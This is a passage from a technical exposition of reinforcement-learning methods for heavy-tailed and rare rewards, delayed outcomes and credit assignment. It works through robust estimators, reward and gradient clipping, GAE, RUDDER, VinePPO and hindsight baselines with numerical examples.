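Their algorithm reaches this order by replacing the ordinary average with a more robust estimate. One such estimate, the *truncated mean*, sets every result beyond a size limit to zero and then averages as usual. The limit for result number $t$ is

$$B_t = \left(\frac{u\,t}{\ln(1/\delta)}\right)^{1/(1+\varepsilon)},$$

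where $\delta$ is the permitted error probability and $u$ is an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}|X|^{1+\varepsilon}$, which the learner has to know in advance. The limit grows with the number of results, so the bias from truncation shrinks towards zero.

The *median of means* requires no such bound to compute. It works in three steps:

1. Divide the results into $k$ blocks of equal size.
2. Calculate the average of each block.
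3. Take the median of these averages.

A few extreme results can distort only a few blocks, so they hardly affect the median. The method assumes that the results are independent and have a finite moment of order $1+\varepsilon$.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, compare it with the ordinary average for results with finite variance $\sigma^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the errors are at most

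$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\delta}} \ \text{ for the average}, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \ \text{ for the median of means}.$$

At an error probability of 0.1%, the ordinary average needs 4.5 times as many results for the same guarantee, but at 5% it has the better guarantee. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a third robust estimator for choices that depend on the situation. Its bound on the total loss depends on the variance of the rewards and only logarithmically on their range.

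None of this solves the rare-loss example. With $\delta$ = 5%, the truncation limit is about 820 at the 500th try, so a loss of 2,000 at that point would count as zero. The limit reaches 2,000 only at about the 3,000th try, by which point there is a 95% chance that at least one loss has occurred. The median of means needs 24 blocks at this error probability, and it stays at +1 until about half of them contain a loss, which takes about 700 tries per block, or 17,000 in total. Even then, the median of means has the wrong sign in about half of all runs, while the ordinary average has the wrong sign in fewer than 2%.

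Robust estimates work well when extreme results are noise that has little to do with which option is better. In the rare-loss example, the extreme result is the only reason to decline. If 500 tries produce no loss, a better estimator can't reveal the risk, because an option that always returns 1 would produce the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson's proof of the best possible accuracy uses the same idea, with two distributions that look identical until a rare value occurs.

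### Clipping and normalization

*Reward clipping* replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit. If the loss in the example is clipped at −10, the mean payoff becomes 0.999 − 0.01 = +0.989. A learner that correctly maximizes this clipped mean is pursuing the wrong objective, and more data makes it more certain of its choice. Any clipping limit smaller than 999 also makes the mean positive.

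Reward clipping was standard in early work on Atari, where scores vary enormously between games. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all nonzero rewards are larger than 1, clipping them to 1 makes the agent maximize how often it scores instead of how much. This can make learning easier, and sometimes the frequency is a good substitute for the total.

Clipping is also reasonable when extreme values come from the scoring formula. *LongR* (2026) trained a language model with a reward defined as a ratio, which could not exceed 1 but had no lower limit. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the overall test score from 36.23 to 36.98. The gain is small, but the result gives no sign that the extreme negative values were useful.

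Dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which option is best. PopArt, a method that rescales learning targets using running statistics of their size, relies on this. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), typical gradient sizes across Atari games spanned more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping or PopArt, almost four with clipping and less than two with PopArt. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent trained on 57 games with PopArt reached a median of 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, it reached about 60% and close to 0%, respectively.

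GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which a large loss increases. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no advantage in a group of $G$ rollouts can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in size. In a group of eight, the advantage for a single large loss is therefore at most 2.65 in size, whether the loss is 2,000 or 2 million.

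Suppose four of the eight rollouts take the option and four decline. The table shows the group's total step. A positive number means a move towards the option.

| Method | No loss (99.6% of groups) | One loss (0.4%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | +2 | −998.5 | −2.0 |
| GRPO | +4 | −1.5 | +4.0 |

Training on more groups doesn't stop GRPO from learning to take the option. The problem would disappear only if each group were large enough to contain many losses, because the standard deviation GRPO divides by would then be about the same in every group. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the group's mean with its median, which keeps one extreme reward from shifting the baseline for the other rollouts but doesn't provide evidence about losses that haven't occurred.

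*Gradient clipping* shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length. In the example, an ordinary payoff moves a learner at 50/50 by 0.5 and a loss moves it by 1,000. If each try's update is clipped to a limit of 1, the average step is about +0.5, which is in the wrong direction. Clipping the batch average instead is less harmful. With 500 tries per batch, the average step has the correct sign if the limit is 1 but the wrong sign if the limit is 0.5.

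The extremes that gradient clipping removes can come from sources other than the rewards. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) traced PPO's very large gradients to outliers in the estimated advantages. These outliers were mostly negative and grew more extreme during training.

A limit on update size that rises over time can avoid the permanent error caused by a fixed limit. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) train a critic that ignores updates above such a rising limit. In a simulated task with 64 situations, they added Pareto noise with $a = 1.4$, shifted to have a mean of zero, to the rewards. The modified critic's average error converged, but an ordinary critic's did not. Because the noise had the same distribution in every situation, the discarded updates contained little useful information.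 Learning is still slow with such noise, since halving their bound on the mean squared error takes at least 11 times as many samples, compared with four times when the variance is finite.

### Training for rare gains

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective on purpose. Their method, TailRL, considers every possible reward threshold $\tau$ and maximizes the average logarithm of the probability of exceeding it:

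$$\int_0^1 \ln P(r > \tau)\,d\tau$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. The logarithm gives more weight to thresholds that the policy rarely exceeds. In a group of rollouts, each threshold has a fixed amount of credit, which the rollouts above it share equally. If four rollouts earn 0, 1, 1 and 5, their weights before centring are 0, 0.33, 0.33 and 4.33. The best rollout therefore counts 13 times as much as the middle ones, although its reward is only five times as large.

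One experiment compared GRPO, RLOO and TailRL for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite slow C++ programs. The reward was the speedup if the new program passed every test, and 0 otherwise. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input, which reliably earns a reward of 1. On new programs, the best of 1,024 attempts had an average speedup of 0.98 with GRPO, 0.96 with RLOO and 7.7 with TailRL. TailRL's programs failed more often, but its mean reward per attempt, 2.92, was still higher than that of GRPO or RLOO.

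The speed measurement in this experiment was deterministic, so a fast program would be just as fast if measured again. When large payoffs come from luck instead, TailRL's objective favours gambling. The earlier example offered a choice between a sure payoff of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. TailRL's objective, extended to payoffs up to 3, is highest when the policy gambles 83% of the time, even though the gamble's mean payoff is only 0.6.

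### Where the missing information can come from

If a simulator can produce the loss on demand, the learner doesn't have to wait for it. *Importance sampling* draws rare events more often than they really occur and multiplies each result by its true probability divided by the probability used for sampling. *FIRE* (2022) applies this to rare failures in computer networks.

In the example, a simulator could produce the loss half the time. A loss then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and contributes −4, while an ordinary payoff has a weight of 1.998 and contributes +1.998. The average is still −1.001, but the standard deviation falls from 63 to 3, so about nine simulated tries estimate the average as precisely as 4,000 ordinary ones.

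The simulator has to get the probability of the loss right, because the option becomes worth taking if that probability is below 1 in 2,001. It also has to include every important way the loss can happen. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for rare outputs of language models. If the altered sampling seldom produces one of the more likely routes to the event, that route gets a very large weight when it appears, and the estimate becomes unstable again.

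It may not be obvious which situations to simulate more often. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats the environment as an adversary that learns to bring about the rare event, and uses importance weights to correct for the event's increased frequency. The paper reports that this approach gave smaller errors than the comparison methods, with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

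When no simulator is available, moderately large losses may help estimate extreme ones. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, minimize the average loss in the small fraction of episodes with the largest losses. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold and use it to estimate losses too rare to appear in the data. The theory applies to a wide range of distributions, but the estimate is sensitive to the fitted shape. Suppose 5% of losses exceed 10 and the fitted scale is 5. By their formula, the average of the worst 0.1% of losses is about 70 if the shape parameter is 0.3, and about 141 if it is 0.5.

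This method would fail for the option that pays 1 or loses 2,000, because that option produces no moderate losses to extrapolate from. Evidence about the 2,000 loss has to come from sources other than the learner's own results, such as the terms of a contract, an engineering analysis or the records of others who have taken the same risk.

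## Outcomes that arrive after many steps

A delayed outcome is hard to learn from because it also depends on what happens after the action. In a 100-step episode where each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the return, the return has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, because the variances add. If the first action raises the expected return by 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is 20 times as large as the effect.

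The average return of $n$ such episodes has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.5, the size of the action's effect, at 400 episodes. This count assumes that the episodes are comparable and that the learner already knows the average return without the action. If it has to estimate both averages, it needs 800 episodes with the action and 800 without to reach the same standard error for the difference. The standard test with 80% power takes about 6,300 of each. With 10 noisy steps instead of 100, all these episode counts would be a tenth as large.

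### The same credit for every step

RLOO and GRPO give every token of a response the same advantage, whether or not its step mattered, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues point out in *VinePPO* (2024). The paper also estimates how much each reasoning step in a set of math solutions changed the chance of a correct answer, and finds that most steps hardly changed it.

Agents that use tools have far longer episodes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on assigning credit to steps, describes episodes of 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn is one response from the model and the environment's reaction. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. If an episode fails because of a wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

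Giving every step equal credit is still right on average. An irrelevant step has an advantage of zero, so its upward and downward updates cancel on average, but in a finite run they don't cancel exactly. Suppose episodes succeed half the time and each contains an irrelevant choice between two phrasings. With a step size of 1 and the value as baseline, each episode moves the parameter for that choice by 0.25 in a random direction. After 25 episodes, the typical drift turns a 50/50 choice into roughly 75/25.

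### Temporal-difference errors and GAE

A critic predicts the value of every intermediate situation, so it can give different steps different credit. The *temporal-difference error* (TD error) of a step measures how much the prediction changed, plus any reward $r_t$ received at that step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

In this example, a four-step task ends in success and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). The critic estimates the chance of success at 50% at the start and at 60%, 20% and 30% after the first three steps. The last three columns of the table show the credit each step gets under three settings of a parameter $\lambda$.

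| Step | Chance before | Chance after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | −0.40 | −0.18 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| 4 | 30% | 100% | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

The column for $\lambda = 0$ contains the TD errors. The column for $\lambda = 1$ contains the final return minus the value before each step. Step 2 was a mistake that cut the chance of success by 40 percentage points, but the full return rewards it because the episode recovered.

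The settings in between come from *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated walking robots. The learner can judge an action by adding up the next $k$ TD errors, which is the same as taking $k$ actual rewards, using the critic's prediction for the rest, and subtracting the value at the start. GAE averages these estimates over all $k$ with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

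$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, all the intermediate predictions cancel, so without discounting the gradient is unbiased however bad the critic is, but it contains the noise of every later step. At $\lambda = 0$, that noise disappears, but the estimate is only as good as the critic.

In the 100-step example, an exact critic would make a large difference. The variance of the estimate is about $1/(1-\lambda^2)$ for $\lambda$ below 1, so the number of episodes needed for one standard error falls as follows:

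| $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | 400 | 41 | 21 | 4 |

These savings require a critic whose value estimates reflect the action's effect immediately. If the estimates don't reflect it until a reward arrives 50 steps later, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the action only $0.95^{50}$, or 7.7%, of the correct credit. The learner then needs about 6,900 episodes instead of 41, and at $\lambda = 0$ it never learns the effect. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because a biased estimate can lead to a poor policy even with unlimited samples.

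### Early luck in the critic

The critic learns from the same outcomes as the policy, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. Suppose the sound option leads to situation A, from which 60% of episodes succeed, and the poor one leads to situation B, from which 50% succeed. After five visits to each, there is a 26% chance that B has more successes than A. For example, if two of the visits to A and three of the visits to B succeed, the critic may estimate their values at 0.4 and 0.6.

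With $\lambda = 0$, a step size of 1 and a policy at 50/50, every update now moves the parameter by 0.05 towards the poor option, whichever option the policy chose. Updates from full returns would be much noisier, but they would average 0.025 towards the sound option. New visits to A can correct the critic, but the policy visits A less often as it moves away from the sound option.

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy while training language models on math problems with PPO. They estimated the true value of intermediate steps by sampling 256 continuations from each. The critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, the usual measure of its quality, but for most of the training it did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. A likely explanation is that most of the variance lies between easy and hard problems, which a critic can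 tell apart without knowing which step is better. The critic was also less accurate later in a solution, where the text resembles the training data less. Of the $\lambda$ values they tried from 0.95 to 1, the best was 1, which makes no use of the critic's later predictions.

### Moving the reward to its cause

*RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), moves the reward to the steps that caused it. It works on completed episodes:

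1. An LSTM, a neural network with a memory, reads the episode step by step and learns to predict its final return.
2. Each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward. If picking up a key raises the predicted return by 40, that step earns 40.
3. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the actual return.

The total reward for each episode stays the same, so the best policy does too, even if the predictions are poor. This holds for a learner that still adds up all later rewards. Learning speeds up most when the learner looks only at the current step's reward, but that works properly only if the redistribution is accurate.

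The new rewards closely resemble TD errors, but the LSTM retains information about earlier events and takes the changes between situations as input. If the input is instead the situations themselves, and every situation after the agent picks up a key shows that it has the key, a network can predict success from the last situation alone and never give credit for picking up the key. When the input is the changes, the key appears only at the step where the agent picks it up, so the network has to retain that information.

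In a test called Trace-Back, the first two of 20 moves decide the return. The right pair gives a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end, while any other pair gives +50 immediately. Two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes to learn this, compared with 186,874 for Q(λ), a standard method that passes value estimates back through the steps. When the delay was 6 steps instead of 20, Q(λ) needed about 14,700 episodes and the slower version of RUDDER about 1,000. Because nothing after the second move affects the return, this task tests how fast information travels backwards, not how well a method handles luck. RUDDER was also significantly faster than methods using full returns in a task where later random events did affect the return.

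Across 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to PPO raised the final score in 29 and lowered it in 23. It did well in games with long delays, raising the score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 820 to 1,350 in Venture. In Hero, the score fell from 32,383 to 15,068, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues attribute to false rewards from the LSTM. They also note that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences, and they trained theirs on chunks of 512 steps.

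Later methods simplified the redistribution. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), some methods directly fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and one spreads the return evenly over all the steps.

### Restarting from the middle

If the learner can return to an intermediate situation, it can measure the value there instead of predicting it. To do this for language models, VinePPO feeds a partial solution back into the model, samples nine continuations and takes the share that succeed as the value. The advantage of a reasoning step is the value after it minus the value before it.

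This estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, and its errors average out because each visit uses new samples. Each estimate is still noisy. At a success rate near 50%, the difference between two averages of nine continuations each has a variance of 2 × 0.25/9 = 0.056, compared with 0.25 for a single final result. Once a solution is certain to succeed or fail, all continuations end the same way, so the remaining steps get no credit or blame, whereas GRPO would keep rewarding or penalizing them.

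Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO on math problems, using the same settings except for the value estimates. The extra sampling made each training step up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, as the table shows.

| Model | Reduction in training steps | Reduction in time |
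|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 9 times fewer | 3.0 times less |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

VinePPO also reached higher test accuracy than GRPO and RLOO. The solutions had at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than the 131,000 in an agent's run.

Feeding the text back in doesn't undo an agent's actions, such as sending an email or changing a database. Zhang shows that a comparison from a restored state is unbiased if both actions start from the same situation, including its hidden parts, and both continuations use the same policy and scoring. Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from the record which action was better. Suppose an agent chose action 1 whenever a hidden setting was on and action 2 whenever it was off, and always succeeded. Action 1 might work in every case and action 2 only when the setting is off, or action 2 might work in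 every case and action 1 only when the setting is on. The text, actions and outcomes would be the same either way.

Of the 42 methods that Zhang examined in detail, 19 explicitly address limited replay. Zhang doesn't rank the methods, because their published results come from different setups. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) compared a new method with nine others, including PPO and RUDDER. Their method simulates how an episode would have gone with some of its actions replaced. They report that the earlier methods took much longer to learn or never converged. But the tasks were small enough to store all values in a table, so the results don't show how the methods would perform in long agent runs.

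### When the outcome takes months

An episode can have few steps and still take a long time. If a company trains a support assistant on whether customers renew their subscriptions after 90 days, it may update the policy many times before the first results arrive. Those results reflect the old policy's mix of actions.

*Importance weights*, the same ratios of new to old probabilities that correct a reused batch, can correct for this too if the system has stored the old probabilities. When the policy's probability of choosing the sound option has risen from 50% to 70%, the squared weights for one decision average 1.16. The weights multiply across decisions, so the average square grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Dividing the number of episodes by this average gives a rough measure of how much information the episodes still contain.

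| Decisions per episode | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared weight | 1.16 | 4.4 | 19 | 1,670 |
| What 1,000 old episodes are worth | 862 | 227 | 51 | less than 1 |

Results from an old policy are almost as useful as new ones for a single decision, but nearly useless for a sequence of 50 unless the policy has changed very little. Capping the importance weights reduces variance but adds bias, as PPO's clipping does. Reweighting also can't estimate the results of actions the old policy never tried.

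*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) avoids these weights by estimating the skill and the luck in each return. On 47 Atari games, its agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established method, with a tenth of the data. The approach needs a model of how the environment responds, and the old data must still cover what the new policy does.

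The company could also keep the policy fixed until the results arrive. It would then need no weights, but learning would be very slow. In the two-option example, copying successes took 13 rounds to raise the sound option's share above 90%. At 90 days per round, that would take more than three years, and the world may change in the meantime.

A faster alternative is to train on an early proxy, such as whether the customer was satisfied on the day. Suppose past records show that 70% of satisfied customers renew and 35% of the others do. If a new style of reply raises the share of satisfied customers from 50% to 70%, the predicted renewal rate rises from 52.5% to 59.5%. The standard test needs about 90 customers for each style if the reward is predicted renewal, and about 785 if it is actual renewal.

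The proxy works like a critic's prediction and can be wrong in the same way. If the new style pleases customers by promising features that don't exist, satisfaction no longer predicts renewal at the old rates, and more ratings only reinforce the wrong style. The company can limit the damage by training on the proxy while it waits and updating the prediction for each style as real renewals come in, but the policy can still learn to make false promises during those 90 days.

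## Removing luck with information from after the decision

The two-option example requires at least 98 episodes for one standard error with any baseline set before the outcome. After an episode, the training data often include information the agent lacked when it acted, such as how the market developed or which cards the opponent held. The baseline can use this information even though the policy can't, because the algorithm computes the baseline only during training.

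Suppose the market is good half the time and bad half the time, and the agent can't tell which in advance. The sound option succeeds 90% of the time in good markets and 30% in bad ones, while the poor option succeeds 80% and 20% of the time. Their average success rates are still 60% and 50%. The table breaks down the returns of the sound option.

| Market and result | Share of episodes | Return | Value | Advantage | Luck from the market | Other luck |
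|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, success | 45% | 1 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Good, failure | 5% | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Bad, success | 15% | 1 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Bad, failure | 35% | 0 | 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

A separate baseline for each market, 0.85 in good markets and 0.25 in bad ones, subtracts the market's luck along with the value. The average step of a learner at 50/50 is still 0.025, but its variance falls from 0.0613 to 0.0388, and the number of episodes needed falls from 98 to 62. The reduction is limited because the market explains only 37% of the variance due to luck. The rest comes from luck within each market, as when an option with a 90% chance of success fails in a good market.

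### The information must be independent of the action

Let $Z$ be the later information and $b(Z)$ the baseline. In a situation $s$, the baseline contributes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b(Z)\,\nabla\ln\pi(a \mid s)\right] = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}[\,b(Z) \mid s,a\,]$$

to the average step. If $Z$ is independent of the action given the situation, the expectation on the right is the same for every action. It then factors out of the sum, and the contribution is zero for the same reason as with an ordinary baseline. If the action influences $Z$, the expectation can differ between actions, and the baseline can bias the gradient.

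In the extreme case, $Z$ reveals the action. The most accurate baseline is then 0.6 after the sound option and 0.5 after the poor one. Subtracting it from the outcome leaves only luck, so the average step is zero.

A partial leak can do more damage. Suppose the learner judges the market by a demand index, which is always high in good markets. In bad markets, the index is high after the sound option, because that option includes an advertising campaign, and low after the poor one. The average return is 0.667 when the index is high and 0.2 when it is low. If the learner uses these averages as its baseline, the baseline is 0.667 after every sound choice and averages 0.433 after poor ones. Sound choices then fall short of the baseline by 0.067 on average, and poor ones exceed it by the same amount. The average step is −0.033, towards the poor option, and more data only reinforces this error.

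Mesnard and colleagues prove that a learner can remove this bias by multiplying the baseline by $\pi(a \mid s)/P(a \mid s,Z)$, the action's probability before seeing the later information $Z$ divided by its probability after. The correction requires every action to remain possible given $Z$. It fails in the example because a low index is possible only if the agent chose the poor option. Even where the correction works, the ratio can add more variance than the baseline removes.

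The condition can be easy to violate by accident. When an agent calls software tools, a list of the failures it ran into isn't safe to use, because the list depends on which tools the agent chose to call. A complete log of when each service was down is safe to use if the agent's own requests don't cause outages.

### Baselines for a known input

The simplest case is an exogenous input that the learner can record. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan et al., 2018) gives the example of a program that distributes incoming jobs between two equally fast servers. Jobs arrive at random times, and their sizes follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. The best policy is to send each job to the server with the shorter queue. But if a burst of large jobs follows a sensible choice, the return is poor, and training with an ordinary value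 baseline penalizes the choice as if it were a mistake.

Mao and colleagues trained the same algorithm with two different baselines, the value and a baseline for the specific sequence of arrivals. The second baseline cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in testing by 33%, and only the policy trained with it came close to the best one. They also show that the value baseline can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

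Learning such a baseline is difficult because it depends on the entire future sequence of inputs. Mao and colleagues first tried a network that takes the sequence as input, but it gave no significant improvement over the ordinary baseline. They then trained on repeated sequences, either with a separate value network for each or with a shared network that adapts to a new sequence after a few episodes. They report more stable training and better final policies in all five environments, which include video streaming over a variable connection and simulated robots walking in wind. Repeating a sequence requires a simulator or a recording that the system can play back.

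The group baselines used for language models can also remove luck when rollouts share an input. In the two-option example, RLOO with groups of eight needs 112 episodes if each rollout gets its own market. If all eight share a market, it needs only about 71, because the mean reward of the other seven already reflects that market. The reduction is this large because the sound option leads by 10 percentage points in both markets. When the better choice depends on the shared input, as with forecasts of a single election, the learner still needs many different inputs.

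### Learning which information is safe

Often nobody has labelled the lucky part of an episode. In the soccer example from the beginning, Alice's team won because of a teammate whose strength she didn't know beforehand. A baseline that included the teammate's strength would have been close to the reward for a win, so Alice's mistakes would have received almost no credit. Mesnard and colleagues developed *counterfactual credit assignment* (CCA) to learn such a baseline from the episodes themselves. It has four parts:

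1. A hindsight network reads the whole episode and condenses it into a summary.
2. A value network predicts the return from the situation and the summary, and this prediction is the baseline.
3. A classifier tries to guess the agent's action from the same two inputs.
4. The hindsight network trains to make the prediction accurate while keeping the classifier's guess no better than the policy's own action probabilities.

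If the summary is fully independent of the action, the gradient is unbiased and the baseline's mean squared prediction error is no higher than the ordinary value's.

Mesnard and colleagues first tested CCA on a one-step task in which the agent had to match one of 21 numbers. The reward included random noise, and after acting, the agent received feedback that mixed information about the number, its action and the noise. As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while CCA was largely unaffected. But CCA also lost performance when the noise was very low. Its summary still contained a little information about the action, so the baseline subtracted part of the reward the agent had earned. Weakening the penalty for including this information made performance much worse. They compare this failure to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes its results to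 chance and stops learning from them.

In a longer task, the agent can pick up a key in one room before collecting ten apples in the next. At the end, it earns 1 if it uses the key to open a door. The apples in an episode are all worth 1 or all worth 10, chosen at random. An agent that collects them all therefore gets a return of about 10 or about 100, and opening the door adds only 1. A standard method with a critic needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while CCA learned to open it quickly and consistently. When the apples were always worth 1, both methods solved the task.

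A third experiment mixed several tasks with large and small rewards into the same episodes. CCA learned all of them in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the standard method had learned only the tasks with large rewards.

Mesnard and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a model of the environment to infer the hidden luck from the result. Suppose the learner in the two-option example never observes the market but knows all four success rates. After choosing the sound option, it can calculate that the probability of a good market is 75% if the choice succeeded and 12.5% if it failed. Averaged over results, the probability is 50% for either option, so a baseline weighted by these probabilities is unbiased. With this baseline, the learner would need about 39 episodes, fewer than if it observed the market directly. But a learner that knows all four success rates already knows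 which option is better. In practice it would have to estimate the rates, and errors in the estimates could bias the gradient.

### Splitting the return into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf turn their equation for the return, with its starting value, agent's advantages and nature's advantages, into a method for estimating all three. In the table above, nature moves twice, once to pick the market and once to pick the result. The method fits three functions to recorded episodes by minimizing

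$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(G - \hat V(s_0) - \sum_t \gamma^t \hat A_t - \sum_t \gamma^{t+1}\hat B_t\Big)^2\Big].$$

The agent's estimated advantages $\hat A$ must average to zero over the policy's actions in each situation, and nature's estimated advantages $\hat B$ must average to zero over the possible next situations after each action. The equation holds for every episode, no matter which policy produced it, so the method can use old data without importance weights.

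Without the constraint on $\hat B$, the fit could attribute the agent's advantage to nature, which would have the same result as using a baseline that depends on the action. To enforce the constraint, the learner needs the probability of each next situation. It usually has to estimate this, and errors in the estimate make it misjudge the agent's actions. Suppose its model gives a 70% chance of a good market after the poor option, when the true chance is 50%. The poor option then appears to succeed 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time, and the learner prefers it to the sound one.

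The 2024 method also assumes that the agent sees the full situation. In 2026, Pan and Schölkopf extended it to partial observation by replacing the situation with the history $h$ of observations, actions and rewards. Nature's advantage becomes

$$B_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,a_t),$$

which covers luck in the immediate reward as well as in the next observation. What counts as luck now depends on what the agent has observed. If it can see the market before choosing, the market is already part of the history, and failing to respond to it is a lack of skill.

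The new version's model of nature also needs less computation, especially for images, because it doesn't reconstruct whole observations as the earlier one did. Instead, it predicts a compressed version of the next observation for each possible move by nature, and training mainly adjusts the closest prediction. This agent matched Rainbow on Atari with a tenth of the data. It also used a much deeper network than the original Atari agents, so that comparison alone doesn't show how much the decomposition contributed. The tests left out games that are especially hard to explore.

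### Rerunning the episode with different actions

With a simulator, a learner can compare what happened with what would have happened if it had acted differently. Li and colleagues replace some of an episode's actions with new draws from the same policy, simulate the result and measure how the return changes. They credit each action with its *Shapley value*, a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. Here it is the average return lost when that action is replaced, taken over every order in which the actions could be replaced one at a time.

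The credits add up to the observed return minus the return of a run in which every action is new. Because that run doesn't depend on the actions the agent took, subtracting its return leaves the average gradient unchanged. Calculating the credits exactly would take too many simulations, so most of the experiments estimate them from one simulated run per episode.

In one of their examples, a coin toss adds 0 or 100 to the return, and the better of two actions adds 1. A policy-gradient learner that picks each action half the time and uses the true value as its baseline would need about 10,000 episodes to bring the standard error of its estimate of the difference between the actions down to 1. If the learner can try both actions with the same coin toss, one pair of trials is enough to measure the difference.

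A second run helps more when it shares more of its luck with the first. In the two-option example, trying both options in the same market takes 31 pairs, or 62 runs in total, as many as with the market baseline. If a single random draw also decided both results, so that the sound option succeeded whenever the poor one did, nine pairs would be enough.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a 100-step task that separates skill from luck. The first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward and later actions have no effect. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and up to 3,000 episodes per run. Without added noise, several earlier methods matched or beat the new one. When every step's reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, the new method beat all the others.

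REINFORCE and PPO could be expected to fail in the noisy version. Choosing the skill branch is worth at most about 0.5 more on average, while the noise from 100 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 30. Even with the true value as baseline, a learner that chose each branch half the time would need roughly 15,000 episodes, five times the limit, for the difference between the branches to equal one standard error.

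Li and colleagues attribute their method's lead to shared noise that cancels in the comparison, but this probably doesn't fully explain it. Their simulation draws new noise once an episode leaves its original path, and replacing the first action can move the episode to the other branch immediately. The method also replays episodes with large credits and simulates them again, which may account for part of the gain.

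In a second task, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the new method always succeeded, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed a quarter as many episodes as PPO but simulated twice as many steps in each, so it used about half as many steps in total. The method requires a simulator that can return to earlier situations, and it assumes that the noise is independent across steps.

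### When elaborate baselines fail to help

Some reported gains from better baselines have had other causes. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) examined baselines that depend on the action taken, which need a correction term to keep the gradient unbiased. Several papers had reported that these baselines greatly reduced variance.

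Tucker and colleagues split the gradient's variance into parts due to the situations visited, the actions drawn and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the actions. In the two-option example at 50/50, the ordinary value baseline already reduces that part to zero, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would not reduce the 98 episodes needed.

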